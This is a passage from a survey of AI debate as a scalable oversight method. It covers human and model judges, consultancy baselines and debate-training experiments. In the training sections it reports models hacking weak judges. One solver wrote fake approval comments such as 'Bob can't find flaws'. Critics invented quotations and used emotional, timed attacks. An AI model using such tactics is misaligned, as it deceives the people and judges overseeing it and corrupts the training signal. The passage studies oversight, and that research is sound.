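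Both players were versions of Llama, mostly with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the judge's labels every iteration. They trained the prover every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from the original model remained almost flat, so training had barely changed the prover. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

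A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The final judgment therefore carried almost no information about the original answer, so neither player had a useful signal to learn from.

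Guan and Hou called this a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how language models learn, and argued that scale alone did not explain it. Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover had no more than 20 updates. The theorem guarantees a reward to provers that can break a claim into relevant subclaims and know the answers, but this prover could do neither. Guan and Hou listed the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and wrote that their results do not refute the framework.

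The study is therefore evidence against this implementation but does not refute the theorem. It illustrates a gap in the theorem, which describes what happens at equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach it. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then freezing it while the prover learns. They would test arguments with hidden flaws only after that. The protocol was designed to handle such arguments, but their experiment did not get far enough to test them.

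## Does listening to a debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

The debaters that Guan and Hou trained never argued well enough for the experiment to test debate. Most experimenters avoid this problem by using people or models that can already argue, without training them further. They measure whether a weaker judge picks the right answer more often after listening to the debate. These experiments can't show whether training would make debaters honest. But if a judge can't recognize the truth even when competent debaters argue for it, rewarding debaters for persuading that judge is unlikely to make them honest.

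### A test with known answers

Scalable oversight is hard to study on the questions it is meant for, because nobody can count a judge's mistakes without knowing the right answers. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which an AI's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the AI under some protocol, and the experimenters check the results against the experts' answers. Julian Michael (2024) explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, experts using it might get reliable answers to questions beyond their own level.

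Debate experiments mostly replace the experts with an answer key and handicap the judge in one of two ways. With an information gap, the judge lacks facts that the debaters have, such as the text of a story. With a skill gap, the judge has the same facts but reasons about them less well. A very capable AI would probably have both advantages over its overseer.

The experimenters then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone and after consultancy. In standard consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is right.

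### Written arguments that did not help

In the first tests on long texts, debate did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, the same question set as Guan and Hou. Fourteen freelance writers read passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories, and wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers, each with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between two answers after at most 90 seconds with the passage. In some rounds they saw only the passage, in some they also saw the quotations, and in some they saw both the quotations and the arguments. The workers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

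The arguments for the two answers did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also used 16 judges who had done well in a trial and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. With quotations alone, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, the judges abstained more often and made mistakes at about the same rate with or without arguments.

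These judges could search the passage themselves, and they could not question the writers. Later experimenters hid the passage.

### Live debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues at New York University recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. In each debate, two debaters who had read a story defended different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read it. Each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

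Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that even someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. Debates were also about a third shorter. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the participants changed in between.

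Judges also stated their confidence and were scored with a proper scoring rule, with a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who immediately said "50%" and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure they would have done better to answer "50%" immediately than to consult a single unreliable expert.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less evidence than the human experts and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a right one.

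Language models became good enough soon afterwards. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters and consultants, and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each speech. The stories again came from QuALITY, and the judges again could not read them. These were the judges' accuracies:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
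|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| **Language model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought human judges close to the minimum of 89% that Khan and colleagues expected from people who had read the stories. The model judge remained well below the 92.5% it scored with the full text.

### What the quotations contributed

A judge who has never seen a story can learn a lot from any genuine quotation from it. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped readers even though arguments did not. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results depended on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

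The amount of quoted text can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better after debates, even though human debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story and human consultants revealed 5.8%. Who chose the quotations mattered more. A dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive passage, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to quote it. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

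This is a real benefit, as in the earlier example of the plagiarized essay, but it may not extend to questions that no quotation can settle. If a judge has every relevant fact and still can't follow the reasoning, the debaters have to explain it, and the judge has to recognize which explanation is sound.

### Judges who have the facts but not the skill

The broadest test came from Google DeepMind. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

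Debate beat standard consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question alone was less encouraging:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 7B** | No better | Worse |
| **GPT-3.5** | Better | Slightly better |
| **Gemini Pro 1.0** | Better | No clear difference |
| **Gemini Pro 1.5** | Better | Worse |

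On the tasks with articles, letting the judge read the article worked better than any debate. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. Debate helped those two judges little or not at all. So most of the gain that Khan and colleagues found when judges had less information than the debaters did not carry over to judges who were only less skilled.

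Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly to blame, because developers train and test language models on answering questions, and judging a debate is a less familiar task. When the researchers told judges to reason step by step, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same. They suggested that a weak judge who relies on its own reasoning may ignore better reasoning from the debaters.

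More capable judges also did better in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. Across the paper's four oversight games, however, oversight became less successful as the supervised model grew stronger relative to its overseer.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

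Kenton and colleagues admitted that consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend a falsehood half the time. If a judge believes a share h of the honest consultants and a share d of the dishonest ones, its accuracy is

½h + ½(1 − d)

A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. According to Michael, the model judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues believed its consultants about 90% of the time. At that rate, even if it had believed every honest consultant, it would also have believed 80% of the dishonest ones and scored only 60%. Its score of 54% is therefore better evidence that the judge was gullible than that debate helps. The human judges were less gullible, and they still scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy.

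Training the judge can make the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer, because the judge learns how far to trust a consultant. The 2026 rerun of the handwritten digit experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, recommends this for all debate experiments. In that study, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the judge could learn.

Another is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2024 as open consultancy. It is closer to how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user is often deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy with their existing transcripts by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.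 They also selected debates in which one side defended the model's own answer and the other had to oppose it.

The model's own answer was right for 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images. Under these conditions, debate no longer had an advantage in overall accuracy. Open consultancy did better on questions with hidden articles, and about as well or better on the others, depending on the judge. But when the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate.

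These accuracy figures understate how much a judge's ability to reject wrong answers matters for training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who approves everything is 84% accurate but rewards all 16 mistakes, so training does not discourage them. If the judge hears an opponent and then approves 76 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, it is still 84% accurate but rewards half as many mistakes.

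There is also a case for keeping the forced version, because oversight has to work on a model that is trying to mislead its overseer, and letting a model defend its honest best guess does not test this. A commenter on the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposed a harsher test, in which researchers would train the consultant to be convincing and also slightly bad, to see whether its honesty had just been luck.

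A model assigned to lie is an imperfect substitute for one inclined to mislead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this problem. Developers also train commercial models to be honest. If such models argue less forcefully for falsehoods, judges will find the truth more easily in both debate and consultancy than they would against a model inclined to mislead them.

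### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which no model had to defend an assigned falsehood. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the full solution, so its only disadvantage is in skill. The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

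The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out an abstract rule and produces a grid of colored squares. Programs or answer keys determined which solutions were correct.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything when most solutions are right. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

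F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge approves, FP the number of wrong ones it approves, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. The same formula gives a score for the verdict "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of the solutions are right and the judge approves them all, it scores 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.378, although its accuracy is 60.8%.

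In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate raised macro-F1 for three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. The gains were 14.0 points for a pair of Gemini models, 15.7 for a pair of Claude Opus models, and 14.0 for the stronger of two Qwen pairings. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Debate had no measurable effect on the gpt-oss pairing or the weaker Qwen pairing. Where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more correct ones.

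For debate to succeed, the critic had to be better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. Where debate failed, the critic was either no better than the judge or ahead by less than a point. Debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The judge also had to check what the critic claimed. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 91% of reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the weaker Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. These two judges tended to summarize the critic's objection as one party's opinion without examining it.

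This explanation is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledged, because it rests on only five pairings. In each pairing, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings were also the more capable ones.

### How much of the gain survives

A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and the macro-F1 scores for each format. "Solution only" means that the judge read neither a defense nor a critique:

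| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic** | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| **Logic** | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| **Code** | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| **Code** | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| **Code** | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
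| **Math** | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| **Math** | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| **Math** | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues counted five successes among these eight, including gpt-oss on mathematics. In that case, however, the judge scored no better with debate than when it saw the solution alone. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's arguments misled the judge. The other four are still gains when compared with the solution alone, and the three from May are gains of 15 to 19 points. So debate can help a judge who lacks skill, not just one who lacks information, at least when the critic has no assigned side.

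In the discussion below the post, Michael worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, since a judge can score higher on it by dividing its verdicts evenly, even if they are random. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, in the three original successes. They calculated that differences in the judges' approval rates could explain only about one point of the macro-F1 gain for the stronger Qwen pairing on code.

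Michael's other objection, that a critic that can agree is not an adversary, is harder to answer. The setup resembled an ordinary grader with an extra step. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was not adversarial, and their results show why this matters. In the three original successes, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. With the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues thought the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, even though it had been told to check for itself. The experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead the judge.

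### Judges who start out wrong

Judges of the QuALITY debates had no prior opinions about the stories, but overseers often have opinions about what they judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can cause systematic errors. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes tests on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and machine judges on less familiar topics.

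The study used 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns, with no hidden text. In total, 507 people took part in the experiments. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while people who questioned a consultant barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but its final score is modest. The percentages imply about 92 people with 53 right answers, and guessing by coin flip would produce at least that many about one time in eleven. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. When several people's verdicts were combined by a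 vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for language models, judging without any implanted beliefs, were mixed:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 79.0% |
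| **Gemma-3-4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had less room to rise than the human judges' and more room to fall. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it would be in a person, because the model may have been following its instruction to hold the belief.

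A model would have to judge most of the debates in training, and these results give little reason to expect a weaker model to be a good substitute for a human judge.

### Why later rounds add so little

In the 2018 debate game, replies are meant to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Experiments without training show little sign that they do. Counter-arguments did not help readers in the second study by Parrish and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect on accuracy. In the successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, removing the rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of the verdicts unchanged, and the critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain.

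The debates between people at New York University are a partial exception. A quarter of the judges' mistakes came in debates they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Skilled debaters may be able to use extra rounds in ways that untrained models cannot.

The free-form format may also be responsible. In these debates, both sides write what they like and the judge weighs the whole exchange. Barnes and colleagues had already abandoned that format, and Khan and colleagues noted that the original proposal was stricter. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the format.

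Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals become useful once debaters are trained to win. For labeling answers without such training, they recommend a procedure that takes less compute, in which one model answers, another criticizes the answer once, and the judge decides.

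## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but for years most researchers tested it only as an aid to judges. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps a weaker judge for some pairs of models. Even where debate helps, the judge can still fail in training, because training keeps moving the debaters toward whatever the judge rewards. If the judge initially makes a mistake in one of a thousand debates, the debaters can learn to exploit it until it decides most of them.

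Training also changes what counts as success. Suppose a model, the solver, answers correctly with probability p, and a judge accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The solver's average reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the solver gets more reward by being right more often, so even a judge that makes many mistakes can provide some useful training signal. But the solver also gets more reward when its wrong answers become more convincing, because the judge accepts more of them. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding an opponent for exposing wrong answers.

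### The first attempts

Anthropic tried debate training in 2023 with versions of its Claude 2 model. The debaters argued about stories from the QuALITY dataset that the judge could not read. Each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because debaters in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Training rewarded the argument the judge preferred and penalized the other, while the judge learned from the correct answers.

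The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but this did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, so the gain came mainly from training the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. They first adjusted the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to match human verdicts on earlier debates, because the standard version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The debater, a small open-weight model called Llama-3-8B, defended an assigned answer in two speeches. During training, it wrote two versions of each speech and continued the debate from both. A variant of DPO then trained it to prefer the version that left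 the judge more confident in its assigned answer.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant the same way. It also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

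They then looked for the source of debate's advantage by giving the judge the consultants' speeches in different ways:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **One consultant** | 68% |
| **A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged** | 72% |
| **A consultant for each answer, read together** | 75% |
| **A debate** | 77% |

Most of the nine-point difference came from the judge hearing both sides. Replies contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech. But having an opponent affected what the models learned. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge that wasn't used in its training. The consultant's skills transferred much less well, which suggests that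 it had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

This experiment could not show whether debate training produces more truthful answers, because the debaters did not choose their answers and could only learn to defend them better.

### A frozen judge and a stronger solver

Google DeepMind ran a fuller test in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed throughout training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of models to supervise the next.

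Each debate went as follows:

1. The solver reasoned in private, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic, which was the same model with different instructions, read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver received a reward of r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received 1 − r.

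If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The rewards always added up to one instead of zero, but this does not affect the best strategies. Kenton and colleagues trained one set of weights to play both roles. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the solution, and with RLVR. Except in RLVR, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

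### Two points higher, and lasting

These were the highest accuracies on problems that the models had not trained on:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| **RLAIF, no critic** | 72.6% |
| **Debate** | 74.7% |
| **RLVR** | 77.3% |

RLVR shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. Debate therefore recovered this share of what was lost by relying on a weak judge:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

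Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but noted that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is less certain than the two-point gain because the RLVR figure comes from a single training run.

In the RLAIF runs, which had no critic, the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept climbing. With debate, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The researchers could find the peak of the RLAIF runs because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see only the rising reward and would have good reason to keep training past the peak. The table therefore makes RLAIF look better than it would be in practice.

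Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the F1 score, and TN is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 5 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.73. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the MCC drops to 0.34. Judge hacking produces this combination of rising reward and falling MCC. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF and held up for much longer under debate.

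To check for the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared, Kenton and colleagues had solvers debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first and then leveled off, with no clear sign of a cycle.

Debate training was slower, however. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

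### What the models learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge by adding comments to its solutions that read as if somebody had already checked and approved them. About 90% of its solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

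One of the solver's wrong solutions concerned a puzzle about a secretary. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order through the day, and the secretary always types the top one. If the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, how many typing orders are possible after lunch? The solver's answer was 2⁷ = 128, because any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile. This count assumes that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and including these cases gives 704. The solver's text continued with "Bob can't find flaws" and predicted an "Easy win," although this version of the game had no critic. The judge accepted the answer of 128.

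In the debates, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge. In one late debate, the solver calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution.

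The critic also learned to nitpick, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, it often said that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while the other told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Training produced the same behavior with both because the reward was the same.

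The reward also overrode instructions to the solver. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, its accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak. The result is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues noted that the test was relatively mild.

### Why critics needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of the critic's responses. Its critiques grew much longer, and it began to win almost every debate because the judge was biased toward long responses. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects almost all solutions, right or wrong, the solver gains almost nothing from being right.

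The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over. They did not limit the private reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

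Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argued that the critic does not have to be honest. Developers keep only the solver's first answer, so they want that answer to face the strongest possible attack, even if it includes lies. They compared the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. But they were disappointed by the actual critiques, many of which consisted of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution because of its catastrophic flaws.

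They attributed part of the critic's advantage to the order of play. The solver must write something that holds up against any critique, while the critic can tailor its attack to what the solver wrote. A word limit offsets this advantage, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake at length. This is a serious drawback because subtle mistakes are the ones a weak judge most needs help with.

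### An extra turn for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. It was unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it depended more on what the debaters wrote. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and no reply. The standard judge gained nothing from the extra turn, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

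In the debates, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used capital letters in its replies and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the solver's reply. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative without identifying an error. The solver replied, accurately, that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed.

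Rebuttals had helped little when the debaters were untrained. This result suggests that they become useful when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to bluff through training.

### Remedies that did not work

Kenton and colleagues tried several alternatives to their main design. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, much as in Christiano's comparison game. They hoped seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool, but the solver learned to hack the judge faster than with RLAIF, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Another version made the solver write short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. The solver's accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

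In preliminary debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws and using frozen critics, which were not trained alongside the solver. Both variants did about as well as RLAIF or worse. They concluded that training the critic together with the solver is essential, but they gave few details of these experiments.

They also trained a critic using the correct answers, while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, the critic could recognize correct verdicts that it couldn't get the judge to accept, which limits how much a better critic can help.

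### Judge hacking with rising accuracy

In 2026, another team trained debaters on competition mathematics and got a less encouraging result. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. The team tried two judges, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B itself. In the longer version of the debate, the critic responded to the solution, the solver replied, and the critic responded again.

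With the weaker judge, the solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained with RLVR. With the stronger judge, all the methods performed similarly because that judge was already almost always right. The team described these results as signs of life. The published curves come from one run of each method, and the team had worked more on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the method without a critic.

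The critics, however, learned to exploit the judge. After the first 50 steps of training on the longer debate, the weaker judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critics had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. Some first said that a solution appeared correct, waited for the solver to reply, and then denounced it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The same tactics also misled the stronger judge, but more slowly.

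Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. The formula for the solver's reward shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge initially accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but after the critic becomes more aggressive, it accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they are still 25 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. Because the training algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, it can still improve the solver as long as right solutions do better than wrong ones.

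Judge hacking by a critic can therefore do less damage than judge hacking by a solver. When a solver hacks the judge, wrong answers win, and the model that users receive learns to give them. A critic that hacks the judge lowers the scores of right and wrong solutions alike, which is tolerable as long as right solutions still score higher. Whether they kept that advantage may explain why accuracy rose in this experiment but collapsed at Google DeepMind when critics could write without limit.

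### Choosing from samples instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that works on scalable oversight, looked for a cheaper test. They used best-of-N, which samples many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pair. If J(s, c) is the judge's confidence in solution s after reading critique c, the ideal choice is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

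max_s min_c J(s, c)

The researchers could adjust the pressure on each player separately. When they kept the best of ten solutions but used an ordinary critique, they strengthened only the solver. If they also chose the most damaging of ten critiques, they strengthened the critic too. Some debates included a rebuttal, with 20 versions for each critique. This required more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per problem, so the main experiment covered only 28 problems, drawn from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (logic puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the Lean language).

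Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the programming answers less accurate, even as the judge's confidence in them rose, but it raised accuracy on the logic puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critic improved accuracy overall and reduced judge hacking on the programming and proof problems. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and logic but worsened them on the proofs.

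Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference to accuracy, but the method could not detect small effects, so the researchers did not rule out a benefit. In a follow-up, one of them examined two uses of extra critiques separately. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, probably by reducing noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

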